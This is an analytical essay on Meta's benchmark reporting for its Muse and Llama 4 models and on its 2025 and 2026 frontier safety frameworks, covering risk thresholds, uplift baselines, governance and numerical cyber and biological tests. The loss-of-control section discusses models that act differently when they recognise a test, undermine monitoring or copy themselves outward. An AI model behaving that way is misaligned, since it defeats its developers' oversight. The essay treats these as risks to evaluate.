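In April, most people could use Muse Spark only through Meta's own products. Meta launched a separate Muse app, a personal agent for everyday tasks, in the United States on September 8. Witman reports that it quickly became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store, with more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower. Fortune later reported Zuckerberg's claim that more than 10 million people had used it.

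These are good numbers for a new app, but they are weak evidence of the model's quality, since Meta can advertise to billions of people on Facebook and Instagram. Download counts also don't measure how many people still used the app a month later.

Blind votes are more informative. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Muse Spark 1.1 ranked sixth on Arena's text leaderboard, with a score of 1,490. That may be a more meaningful result than the experimental variant's second place in April 2025, because Arena now has a rule against mismatched versions.

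Meta has done less well at winning back developers who want open-weight models. Muse Spark was its first leading model with private weights, although Meta said it hoped to open later versions. On August 10, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, under the Apache 2.0 license. Artificial Analysis (2026) called this Meta's most permissive license yet, with almost no limits on commercial use.

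By October 15, however, the leading American open-weight model on the Intelligence Index came from Nvidia. A week later, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered in fourth place overall, and Artificial Analysis expected it to lead the open-weight models. Before Llama 4, Meta had wanted to make the best model that anyone could download. Its models are much better now, but the best of them cannot be downloaded.

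### Has Meta changed how it reports benchmarks?

When Muse Spark launched, Kahn warned readers that Meta had admitted using specialized, unreleased models to raise Llama 4's scores in several areas. Kahn overstated the admission, since Meta conceded only that it had used one chat-tuned variant on one leaderboard. But Kahn was right that Meta's results needed checking.

Meta now gives much more detail about how it runs its tests. Its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* explains how many times the model attempted each problem, which tools it could use and which other models graded its answers. Meta averaged four runs on GPQA Diamond to reduce the effect of luck. It also blocked the model from visiting several websites that might have contained answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

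Meta also disclosed that it had repaired the automatic checks for five of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, three because even the correct solution failed and two because of trouble with internet access. These repairs could have changed a score by at most one percentage point.

Meta's comparison with rival models was mostly fair. It set every model to its highest reasoning effort. For most tests, it reported the higher of a rival's published score and Meta's own measurement. It left out a score for xAI's Grok on one test because it suspected that a technical mismatch had made the score too low. For two benchmarks, Meta took all the scores from Artificial Analysis instead of running the tests itself.

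Meta acknowledged that when it had to test rivals' models on agentic tasks, it ran them in the software it used for its own models, which might not have suited them. The document links to public code for several benchmarks, but not to this software, so outsiders can't repeat every test exactly. Still, readers can learn far more about these scores than about Llama 4's, which a Stanford assessment had given no credit for reproducibility.

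### Are the tested models the released ones?

In July, Meta began naming the versions of a model that it had tested. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) distinguishes the model on its own, the deployed system with its safeguards, and a "helpful-only" version that Meta had not trained to refuse requests. The helpful-only version exists mainly for safety tests, since refusals can hide what a model is able to do. If Meta had labeled the versions of Llama 4 this way and given an Arena score for each, there would have been no scandal.

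Some of Meta's best results still came from versions that most people couldn't use. In April it advertised 58% on Humanity's Last Exam for "Contemplating mode," in which several copies of Muse Spark work on a problem together. Meta was only beginning to offer this mode when it published the score. *Life After Llama*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% for the ordinary reasoning mode. The two scores don't conflict, because they are for different modes, but someone who saw only the 58% would have expected too much from the version available that day.

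A clearer example came in September. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, Meta's published results for Muse Spark 1.3 used "max" reasoning effort, a version developers could not yet buy. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* reported that Meta would release it after more safety testing.

This resembles the Maverick episode, since Meta was again promoting a product with scores from a version it had not generally released. But Meta stated the setting, and the difference was small. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave the limited "max" version 62 points and the available version 61. One point seems unlikely to have led many developers to a bad decision. The "max" version now has a listed price, so Meta apparently did put it on sale. The delay for safety testing also counts in Meta's favor, even though it meant Meta advertised the results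 early.

Meta changed the arrangement again with Muse Wonder. It announced that developers could use the weaker Muse Wonder through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model. Only paying subscribers to Meta's coding product could use Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56. Meta clearly labeled the two models, but a developer building an app on its API would get the weaker one.

Meta has been less forthcoming in choosing which rival models to compare with its own. Weiss noted that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 without comparing it with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that same week, so Meta could hardly have tested it in time. But Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on a public coding leaderboard, where it beat Meta's model. Meta did much the same in 2025, when it compared Llama 4 with GPT-4o but not o1.

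### The lava lamp

Muse Wonder's launch also brought a new accusation that Meta had trained the model to do well on benchmarks at the expense of everything else. Huxiu's *Meta发布Muse Wonder后实测翻车* (2026) describes how a tester called BridgeMind asked the model to build a transparent, moving lava lamp. The model failed, and Elon Musk made fun of it. Meta conceded that the model was weak at 3D work, according to the Chinese technology site Leiphone. The model's launch page, however, featured a playable 3D kitchen game.

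One failed lamp is weak evidence about how the model performs on other tasks. A more useful criticism concerned SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects on which Meta reported a higher score than its rivals. Each model ran in different agent software, with GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's model in Claude Code. The test therefore compared each model together with its software, and Meta's lead may have come partly from the software.

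But no choice of testing software would have satisfied everyone. In April Meta had tested some rivals in its own software and admitted that this might lower their scores. Letting each model use its maker's tools is fairer to the rivals, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. Either method is defensible as long as readers know which one was used.

In its launch announcement, Meta responded to the broader charge that it tunes its models to benchmarks, which AI developers call "benchmaxxing." Its researchers plotted each model's performance on the kinds of task they had focused on late in training against its performance on kinds they had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the pattern for Muse Spark 1.3 would have predicted, which is some evidence that it had learned more than how to pass familiar tests. But Meta decided which tasks counted as unfamiliar, and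 it compared Wonder only with its own earlier model, so the chart can't show whether Meta tunes its models to benchmarks more than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

Outside tests broadly support what Meta has said about the Muse models' abilities. In April, Meta reported that Muse Spark was near the top but behind on several tests, and Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth. In October, Meta called Muse Wonder a frontier model, and the Full version tied for second. These rankings are good evidence that Meta's claims about the Muse models were not as misleading as the Maverick score.

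Meta's individual results are now harder to check, however. People who doubted Llama 4's scores could download Maverick and run the same tests on their own computers. Muse Spark launched without a public API, so testers needed Meta's permission for API access. Meta has since opened an API to developers, but it still runs the models on its own servers, and outsiders can't inspect the weights to confirm that the current model is the one Meta tested.

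## What did Meta's 2025 safety framework require of Llama 4?

Llama 4's open weights let outsiders check Meta's benchmark scores, but they also meant that Meta couldn't monitor how people used the models or take them back. Meta therefore needed to find out before release whether Scout or Maverick could help someone make a biological weapon. Its procedure for this was version 1.1 of the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), dated February 3, two months before the launch.

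Meta's 2025 framework required the company to do a good deal of testing but disclose very little. The document also gives two definitions of the models it covers, and Llama 4 probably didn't meet one of them.

### Working back from a catastrophe

Meta wrote the framework to keep a promise it made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish policies for handling severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A forum post announcing Meta's policy, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, predicted that several other companies would publish theirs the same week.

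Meta started with catastrophic outcomes and worked backward, whereas many developers' policies start with a dangerous capability and set a limit on it. For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, which describe how someone might use a model to cause it. It then listed the enabling capabilities a model would need for each scenario, and its testers look for these. For the automated break-in in the first row of the table, one enabling capability is solving complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional.

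| Catastrophic outcome | Threat scenario, in brief |
|---|---|
| Automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | A model carries out the whole attack, far more cheaply than hired criminals or very quickly |
| Automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular software | A model finds flaws that would take expert teams a month or more |
| Widespread economic damage from long-running scams | A model runs the scam from winning the victim's trust to moving the money |
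| Spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills | Small groups learn to carry out complex laboratory work |
| Spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled groups | A well-resourced group produces a dangerous agent at scale, or strengthens a weaker one |
| Development of new kinds of high-impact biological weapon | A group with extensive resources develops one much faster |

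Meta included an outcome only if it met four tests:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a chain of causes leading to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill, using existing tools.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or could do nothing feasible to prevent them.

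These tests keep the framework practical, because Meta can only run experiments on dangers it can describe. But the last test excludes harm that builds up slowly, unless it can't be remedied, and the tests may also exclude dangers that nobody yet knows how to simulate. METR's comparison lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also covered AI that speeds up AI research. Meta mentioned automated research only as something that might make a model's other capabilities easier to enhance.

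*Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a critique by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called it strange to consider only deliberate misuse when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend of 2025. Meta could have argued that it had no plausible scenario for a catastrophe caused by an agent acting on its own, but it didn't make that argument in the framework or explain which of the four tests such risks had failed.

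### Three thresholds

Meta begins testing before a model is finished. Its staff predict what the model will be able to do and choose a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies'. They then test an early version for capabilities that would enable a threat scenario. Training continues if the model lacks them; otherwise, the testers investigate whether it could carry out the scenario, and they usually repeat the tests as training ends.

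The results determine the model's risk threshold, as the framework calls its ratings.

| Threshold | What the model does | Decision | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | Gives significant uplift toward a scenario but doesn't enable anyone to carry it out | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
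| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift | Release | Depends on the release plan |

"Uplift" is the improvement in what a person can do with the model's help. Meta would not release a model rated either high or critical risk. The difference between the two ratings matters mainly inside the company, where engineers may keep developing a high-risk model but not a critical one.

Even the requirement to stop development has an exception. If a model appears to reach the critical threshold, Meta pauses development and checks whether any remaining obstacle would prevent the catastrophe in the threat scenario. For example, a model might explain a laboratory procedure perfectly to someone who still can't obtain the materials. Meta would then add that obstacle to the framework as a new scenario and retest the model, which could lower its risk rating from critical to high. This is reasonable if the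 obstacle is real, but it lets Meta rewrite the test after a model has failed it, when stopping would be most expensive.

An unnamed "leadership team" makes the final decision. It considers the risk that remains after safeguards and can approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta gave no numerical cutoffs because it thought the science of testing wasn't good enough to support them. Experts decide what counts as significant uplift, and senior managers approve their conclusion. For models below the critical threshold, Meta also considers the benefits, which it admits are hard to measure and partly a matter of judgment.

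Open weights make safeguards harder to enforce. Meta's examples of safeguards include misuse filters and extra training, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters and retrain it. In the framework, Meta promises to consider how a model is released and what tools an attacker might add. Oddly, its explicit promise to test how well safeguards hold up applies to models it is not considering for external release.

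### What does "uniquely enable" mean?

In an appendix, Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" in an outcome. A model is critical only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model."

*FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, presents this kind of test as a way to deal with capabilities with both good and bad uses. The Center for AI Policy asked what happens if another model could also enable the same scenario. Under the appendix's definition, the scenario could then occur without Meta's model, so Meta's model would not count as critical, however much it helped.

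The same discount can reach the high threshold. To measure uplift, Meta may run a study in which some people have the model and a control group does not. Meta allows the control group "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models." Suppose that 5% of people can complete some dangerous task with textbooks and the internet alone, 30% can do it with a rival's model as well, and 32% can do it with Meta's. The two ways of measuring uplift give very different results:

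$$32\% - 5\% = 27 \text{ points over no AI}$$

$$32\% - 30\% = 2 \text{ points over the rival's model}$$

These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. Two points might not count as significant uplift, in which case Meta could rate the model moderate and release it. If the rival used the same test, it could cite Meta's model in the same way, so each company could release a dangerous model because the other had one.

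Other developers chose baselines that don't move as AI improves. In the excerpts METR collected, OpenAI compares how much its models help novices make known weapons with the "baseline of tools available in 2021," and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Like Meta, though, OpenAI and Anthropic took their rivals into account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that both had left themselves room to adjust their safeguards in response to other developers. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections.

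Counting rivals' models is defensible when a dangerous model is already free to download, because Meta would protect nobody by withholding a similar one and the public would lose its benefits. The argument is much weaker when the rival's model is closed. Its developer can watch for suspicious requests, ban users and fix weaknesses, none of which Meta can do for a copy of Llama on somebody's own computer. The framework's definition doesn't distinguish between downloadable and closed models.

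The standard is also unusually lenient toward a developer that has fallen behind. If several rivals have better models, a threat scenario that Meta's model enables is probably possible already, so Meta would almost never have to stop developing a model in a field where it trailed. In 2026 Meta changed the standard's wording from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute."

The Center for AI Policy also complained that a model could escape the stricter thresholds by lacking just one of the enabling capabilities for a scenario. This is only partly right. Meta does look for all of those capabilities before testing whether a model can carry out a scenario, but a model that greatly improves someone's performance on one key task can still be high-risk, which is enough to block its release.

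### How did the framework compare with others?

On paper, Meta's framework was more complete than average. METR looked for nine elements, including thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development, in the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025, and found all nine in Meta's. METR recorded only whether each element was present, not how good it was.

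Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI also assessed what the policies promised rather than how well the promised processes were designed, but in much more detail. They scored the same companies' policies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta came fourth with 21%, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and the Emirati company G42 (24%). The median was 18%. All the scores were low because the researchers deliberately used a demanding standard.

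Meta did best where it had been specific. Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score of any company for describing the outcomes it would not accept and for modeling risks, the latter because it had published concrete threat scenarios. It was also among the four top scorers for its commitment to halt development, though they criticized it for tying that commitment to the "uniquely enable" condition. Meta did badly on oversight, scoring 15% for governance and zero for internal audits. It scored 10% for the standard its safeguards against misuse had to meet, because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate" levels without defining the term.

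The same paper notes that AI Lab Watch, another project that scores developers, gave Meta a lower score of only 5% overall. Stelling and colleagues say the scores differ because their study covered only the frameworks, while other assessments also consider things like safety research and what companies publish about their models.

### Did the framework cover Llama 4?

In the introduction, Meta applies the framework to forthcoming models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models." In the appendix, it defines frontier AI as models that "exceed" those capabilities. The discrepancy may have been careless drafting, but under the appendix's wording, a developer that trails its rivals has no obligations under the framework until it passes them.

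Scout and Maverick clearly fail the narrower test, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and reasoning models such as o1 were better at the hardest tasks. Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release* noted that even the Arena score Meta used from its experimental variant was just below Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Behemoth, a very large unreleased model, has a somewhat better case because of the science and mathematics results Meta announced, but it also trailed the best reasoning models.

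The words "match or exceed" are harder to apply. Equaling GPT-4o, which was almost a year old, should not be enough to match the most advanced models. But according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta claimed to outperform closed competitors in three size classes. It also advertised an "industry-leading" context length for Scout, and the framework doesn't explain whether it covers a model that leads in only one respect. The case that the framework covered Llama 4 gets stronger the more one trusts Meta's advertising.

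The framework's process starts when Meta is planning a model, but the framework has no rule for a model that is in scope when planned and out of scope when finished. This may have happened with Llama 4, which The Information reported had disappointing results during development.

I would be too generous to Meta if I considered only the benchmarks, because a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world.

 

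METR reports that OpenAI considered its deep research model, before safeguards, "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. A developer a few months behind could reach the same level with an open-weight model without OpenAI's monitoring. If that developer's framework applied only to models that "exceed" existing capabilities, it would not cover a model that merely matched them.

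There is no sign that Meta claimed this exemption for Llama 4. Its published material suggests that it carried out at least part of the process.

### What did Meta disclose about Llama 4's safety?

The main source is the model card for Scout and Maverick, reproduced in Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct* (2025). It lists three "critical risks," one of which, child safety, is outside the framework.

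For cyberattacks, Meta worked out which capabilities an attacker would need, then devised challenges to test for them in Llama 4 and "peer models." The challenges tested whether the models could automate attacks, find and exploit security flaws, and automate harmful workflows. Meta concluded that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes." It gave no scores and didn't name the peer models.

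Meta disclosed even less about chemical and biological weapons. It said it had used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of malicious actors," and had done additional red teaming. It didn't report what the tests found, even in general terms. The section's heading also mentions radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, but Meta described no specific tests for those.

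The cyber conclusion is believable. Maverick was poor at working on large, real programs, so it probably could not have broken into a well-defended company by itself. Meta's silence on biology and chemistry is more troubling because science was one of Maverick's strengths. The model did well on GPQA Diamond, and the framework lists graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry as an enabling capability. Answering exam questions is a long way from being able to make a weapon, and Meta's tests should have measured that gap.

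Meta didn't cite the framework in the Llama 4 model card or give either model a risk threshold. But the card's phrase "catastrophic threat scenario outcomes" closely resembles the framework's language, and the cyber tests follow its method of working from scenarios to capabilities, so Meta's staff probably used the framework, at least for cybersecurity. Since only a moderate rating allowed a release, Meta must have either rated both models moderate or decided that they were out of scope, but the card doesn't show which.

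The version of the model card that Microsoft hosts for its cloud customers, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, describes the cyber tests but omits Meta's conclusion.

The card gives more detail on everyday safeguards. Meta recommended that developers use protective tools, including Llama Guard, which filters prompts and answers. In its own safety evaluations for common uses, Meta tested the model together with an earlier version of that filter, Llama Guard 3. That is a sensible way to test a finished product, but the results may not apply to someone who downloads the model and runs it without the filter. Meta published no results from these evaluations either.

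The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what seven developers had disclosed. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, described the tests and counted pages.

| Developer | Model | Total pages | Pages on frontier risks | Numerical results for biological and cyber risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus | 122 | 36 | Yes |
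| OpenAI | o3 | 31.5 | 16 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | No |

Page counts are a crude measure. Anthropic's document covered two models, and Anthropic had more to explain because it judged that Claude 4 Opus might help with weapons development. The last column is more informative, since Meta was the only one of the four to give no numbers. Meta still did better than three other developers, as the Future of Life Institute found no tests of these dangers for DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 or Zhipu's GLM-4. R1 is the most relevant comparison because it was the open-weight model Meta was trying to beat, and DeepSeek had released it with no published safety evaluations.

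Stanford CRFM took a similar view, giving Meta credit for disclosing the risks it considered and for publishing thresholds. It gave no credit for the results of Meta's risk evaluations, for naming outside organizations that had tested Llama 4 before its release, or for showing how much Meta's safeguards helped.

None of this clearly broke the framework. Meta had promised only to "continue sharing relevant information" about how it develops and evaluates models, through channels such as model cards and research papers. It had not promised to publish test results or a model's rating. The lack of a research paper on Llama 4 comes closest to a breach. Meta had described Llama 3 in a long research paper, and the framework refers readers to the Llama papers for details of earlier safeguards. For Llama 4, the European Open Source AI Index found no paper, only a web page with a general introduction.

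## What did Meta change in the framework in April 2026?

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, requires the company to publish a risk threshold and the scores from its tests for biological, chemical and cyber dangers for every release it covers. Meta published neither when it launched Llama 4. The framework is dated the day before Meta released Muse Spark and ends with a log of what changed.

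In the log, the instruction for a model at the critical threshold changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations," and the instruction for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." The rules under these headings changed much less than the headings did, and several other changes made the framework stricter. It would therefore be mostly wrong to conclude from the headings that Meta had dropped its firmest promises just when it had a strong model to sell.

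### The two versions compared

The last column of the table is a judgment, not something Meta wrote.

| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical threshold | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Mostly renamed |
| High threshold | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Settles an ambiguity in Meta's favor |
| Moderate threshold | "Release" | "Deploy" | Renamed |
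| Main standard | Model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Model could "substantially contribute" to one | Tighter |
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control | Tighter |
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models (in the appendix, only those that exceed them) | Those likely to beat Meta's earlier models, or the most advanced ones, in a risk area, or trained with at least 10^26 operations | Tighter |
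| Numerical tests | None | Several, some only as illustrations | Tighter |
| Who decides | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Clearer, but more concentrated |
| What Meta publishes | "Relevant information" | A preparedness report for each covered release | Tighter |
| Review | No schedule | At least every 12 months | Tighter |

The log omits some important changes. For example, Meta can no longer lower a rating from critical to high by adding another obstacle as a new threat scenario, although testers may still consider obstacles such as access to a laboratory.

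Meta also partly fixed the problem of comparing its models with its rivals'. It still considers only catastrophes that nobody can bring about with existing tools, but it no longer counts general-purpose AI among those tools. This means a danger can't drop out of the framework just because another company's model has made it possible. Meta now also promises to test the safeguards of every covered model against attack, including the models it plans to release.

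One unlisted change loosens the rules on access to critical and high-risk models. Meta now promises "heightened access controls" for them but no longer specifies who may have access.

### How much changed under the headings?

In 2025, Meta's framework marked high-risk models "Do not release" and, just below that, called for reducing their risk to moderate. Moderate-risk models were marked "Release," so Meta could presumably have released a high-risk model once its safeguards were good enough. But elsewhere the framework stated flatly that Meta would not release a high-risk model externally, and it never explained whether safeguards could change a model's rating.

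The 2026 framework separates the two steps. Meta first rates the model without safeguards to determine what protection it needs. It then assesses the residual risk with the safeguards in place, and may deploy the model only if that risk is moderate or lower. Meta would have reached the same decision under a generous reading of the old rules, but a strict reading would have prevented it from releasing the model.

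The difference mattered almost at once, because Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model high-risk for chemical and biological dangers before safeguards. Meta had also given early versions to a small share of its users, with chemical and biological safeguards on. Its staff therefore very probably knew, while finishing the new framework, that Muse Spark might cross the high threshold. A day before the launch, Meta removed the one sentence that critics could have quoted against it. No document shows that this was the reason for the change, and the old wording did need clarifying, but Meta should expect some suspicion for settling the ambiguity in its own favor at that moment.

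Meta replaced the label "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations," which describes its rule less accurately. Under the old version, Meta would pause work on a critical model until it had "identified" adequate safeguards. Meta must now define, implement and validate them before continuing, which is more demanding. According to the new text, the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development," so in practice Meta would have to stop.

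A model also counts as critical if its deployment would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta can't mitigate the risk. The new heading hardly makes sense in this case, because Meta can't deploy a model with safeguards that don't exist. The one weakness in the table of thresholds is that it allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels," which it doesn't define, whereas the main text requires them to be moderate or lower.

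### Two hypothetical models

Under the 2025 framework, a Meta model that gave attackers real help with a biological weapon would not be critical if they could get similar help elsewhere, because the attack could happen without the model. If Meta measured uplift against rival models, it could even rate the model moderate and release it.

The old definitions also left a gap between the two top ratings. The high threshold applied to a model that gave significant uplift but did not enable anyone to carry out a threat scenario, and the critical threshold to one that uniquely enabled it. Neither definition covered a model that enabled the scenario but was not the only one that could.

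Under the 2026 framework, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it. It doesn't have to be indispensable, so the hypothetical model would be high-risk, and Meta could release it only with safeguards that worked. The new framework also closes the gap. But Meta has not quite removed the old discount, because the control group in an uplift study, as Meta defines it, still has access to "existing AI models." If Meta relied on such a study alone, it could still conclude that its model added little. Meta says it will also compare results with the performance of human experts where possible, a baseline that doesn't change when a rival releases a better model.

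Meta slightly exaggerates this improvement in the change log, where it describes "substantially contribute" as replacing "uniquely enable" for both the high and critical thresholds. The old standard for high risk was significant uplift, which is fairly similar to being a material factor, and "uniquely enable" is still one of the two routes to a critical rating.

The consequences are greatest if Meta wants to publish the model's weights, as it did for years with its best models. Meta must then assume that attackers can retrain the model, and must itself train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate how capable it could become. The safeguards must withstand such retraining. Since retraining can strip out a model's refusals, it would be very hard for a high-risk open-weight model to qualify.

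If Meta built a model that trailed those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but was better at hacking than any earlier Meta model, the 2025 framework would not have covered it under either of its definitions. The 2026 framework covers any model that is "reasonably likely" to beat Meta's existing models in one of the risk areas. Meta would therefore have to test the model, rate it and publish a preparedness report, even if the rating was moderate.

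This removes the exemption for a developer that has fallen behind. Once Meta finds that a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards, the framework also covers every later model likely to be at least as advanced, however far ahead Meta's rivals are.

Llama 4 would almost certainly have qualified, since it was much better than Llama 3 at science and programming. It would not have qualified by the amount of computation. By the usual rule of thumb, Scout, which Meta trained on more text than Maverick, needed about

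$$6 \times (17 \times 10^{9}) \times (40 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.1 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, or 4% of the new threshold. The largest Llama 3 reached only 38% of it. The 10^26 figure will also catch fewer dangerous models as training methods become more efficient. It is useful as a backstop, because it leaves Meta no room to argue about whether a very large model is likely to be capable.

### What do the numerical tests require?

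The new cyber tests start with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower and doesn't have to test further.

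A model can reach 75% without being at all reliable. If it had a 13% chance of success on every attempt, and the attempts were independent, its chance of solving a challenge within ten attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{10} \approx 0.75$$

At the other extreme, a model that always solved the same three-quarters of the challenges and never the rest would get the same score. Either way, the first test is cautious, as a screening test should be. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated high, and Meta must run harder tests before deploying it as planned.

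Confirming that rating requires much more. In one of Meta's two examples, the model must complete a whole attack on a realistic corporate network, at least once in ten attempts, without setting off the standard defenses. In the other, it must produce working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software and could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss. A model that did most of a skilled attacker's work but needed a person to finish the job could fail to meet either example, although it would surely be a material factor in the attack. Meta lists the automation of a single difficult step among its harder tests, but doesn't give success at that step as an example of what earns a high rating.

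Meta's best-defined numerical requirement for biology concerns safeguards rather than capabilities. The model must refuse or otherwise respond safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test that includes questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. The requirement falls to 40% when the questioner uses known tricks to get around the safeguards.

The second figure sounds dreadful, but Meta's wording leaves its meaning open. It asks for 40% safe responses "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical collection. This could mean that the model resists 40% of attempts overall. Someone who made three independent attempts would then have a 94% chance of at least one unsafe answer:

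$$1 - 0.4^{3} \approx 0.94$$

Or it could mean that a question counts as safe only if the model withstands every attack on it. With ten independent attacks, a model would need to resist each one about 91% of the time to pass, since

$$0.91^{10} \approx 0.4$$

The first would be a weak requirement and the second quite a strong one. Neither calculation measures the actual danger, because real attempts aren't independent and someone with an unsafe answer would still have much to do before they had a weapon. But a reader can't tell from the framework how much protection the 40% figure offers. Meta also calls these numbers illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models or riskier releases. They are still an improvement on the 2025 framework, which left "moderate" undefined.

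### Loss of control

Meta defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down powerful AI systems, with no feasible way to regain it. Its 2025 framework covered only deliberate misuse by people, so loss of control is the largest addition to the list of risks.

Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually happen if AI systems escaped control, and it doesn't try to list the possible disasters. It concentrates on two abilities that could fail first. One is a developer's ability to judge a model's safety before deploying it, which would suffer if AI sped up AI research too much or if models behaved differently when they recognized a test. The other is the ability to monitor a model at work.

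Meta first uses simple exercises to test whether a model has the basic skills it would need to undermine either kind of control. If it does, Meta runs more realistic exercises and looks at whether the model tends to use those skills without being asked to. A model without the skills gets a rating of moderate or lower.

Meta's framework now covers AI that accelerates AI research, as those of its leading rivals already did in 2025. Its binding rules still leave out some of the most familiar fears about AI, which Meta lists as "emerging" risks that need more research. These include a model copying itself to outside computers, people gradually losing the skill to supervise AI, AI control of drones and other physical systems, and nuclear and radiological weapons. For nuclear weapons, Meta argues that the main obstacle is getting the materials, not the knowledge.

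### Who decides?

The published framework now identifies the two positions responsible for releasing a model. The Director of Alignment and Risk assesses the risks and prepares the reports, supervised by the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang. Together they assign the risk threshold, and Wang must approve the deployment.

But Wang also runs MSL and the lab that trains Meta's largest models, and Weiss describes the company's whole AI push as taking place under him. Wang is therefore responsible for producing a competitive model, managing the official who judges its dangers, and deciding whether to release it. Even a very careful person would find this position uncomfortable, especially since, by Wang's own account, Meta's chief financial officer is also pressing him for a success.

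The framework doesn't clearly give the director a veto. One passage lets "the Chief AI Officer or the Director" ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. Wang's approval is therefore necessary, and apparently sufficient even if the director objects.

There are good arguments for making Wang responsible for safety, but they don't explain why nobody outside his chain of command has an explicit power to stop him. Wang has the authority to stop a training run and to give the safety staff computing power, and the framework requires him to provide enough resources for state-of-the-art work. A separate risk office with no say over Meta's computers might be more independent but achieve less. Naming one senior person also makes it harder for everyone to blame a committee afterward.

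Meta describes other checks, including a company-wide risk review of every new launch, an internal governance team that periodically examines how Meta manages risk, and a board of directors that oversees compliance. The company-wide review could block a launch, since it must show beforehand that the risks are under control. But it may depend on the kind of staff Meta cut in October 2025. Meta doesn't explain how any of these bodies would overrule the Chief AI Officer about a catastrophic risk.

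Meta plans to give employees a confidential way to report problems, with the option of anonymity and protection from retaliation, but it was still developing the procedure when it published the framework. Reports will go to the internal governance team, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and Wang, the Chief AI Officer. Including the governance team makes a complaint harder to suppress, but an employee who thought Wang had ignored a danger might still hesitate to send a report that he would receive.

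The preparedness reports are probably the strongest check, because outsiders can read them. For each risk area, they must give the test results, the safeguards, the rating and the reasons for releasing the model. They must also compare the model with similar ones and describe any known flaws that make the tests less reliable. Meta may remove trade secrets but has to explain why, as far as it safely can. It must update a report after a major incident, or if it releases the weights of a model it had kept closed. The obvious weakness is that Meta doesn't have to publish a report before people start using the model. It promises each one "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment."

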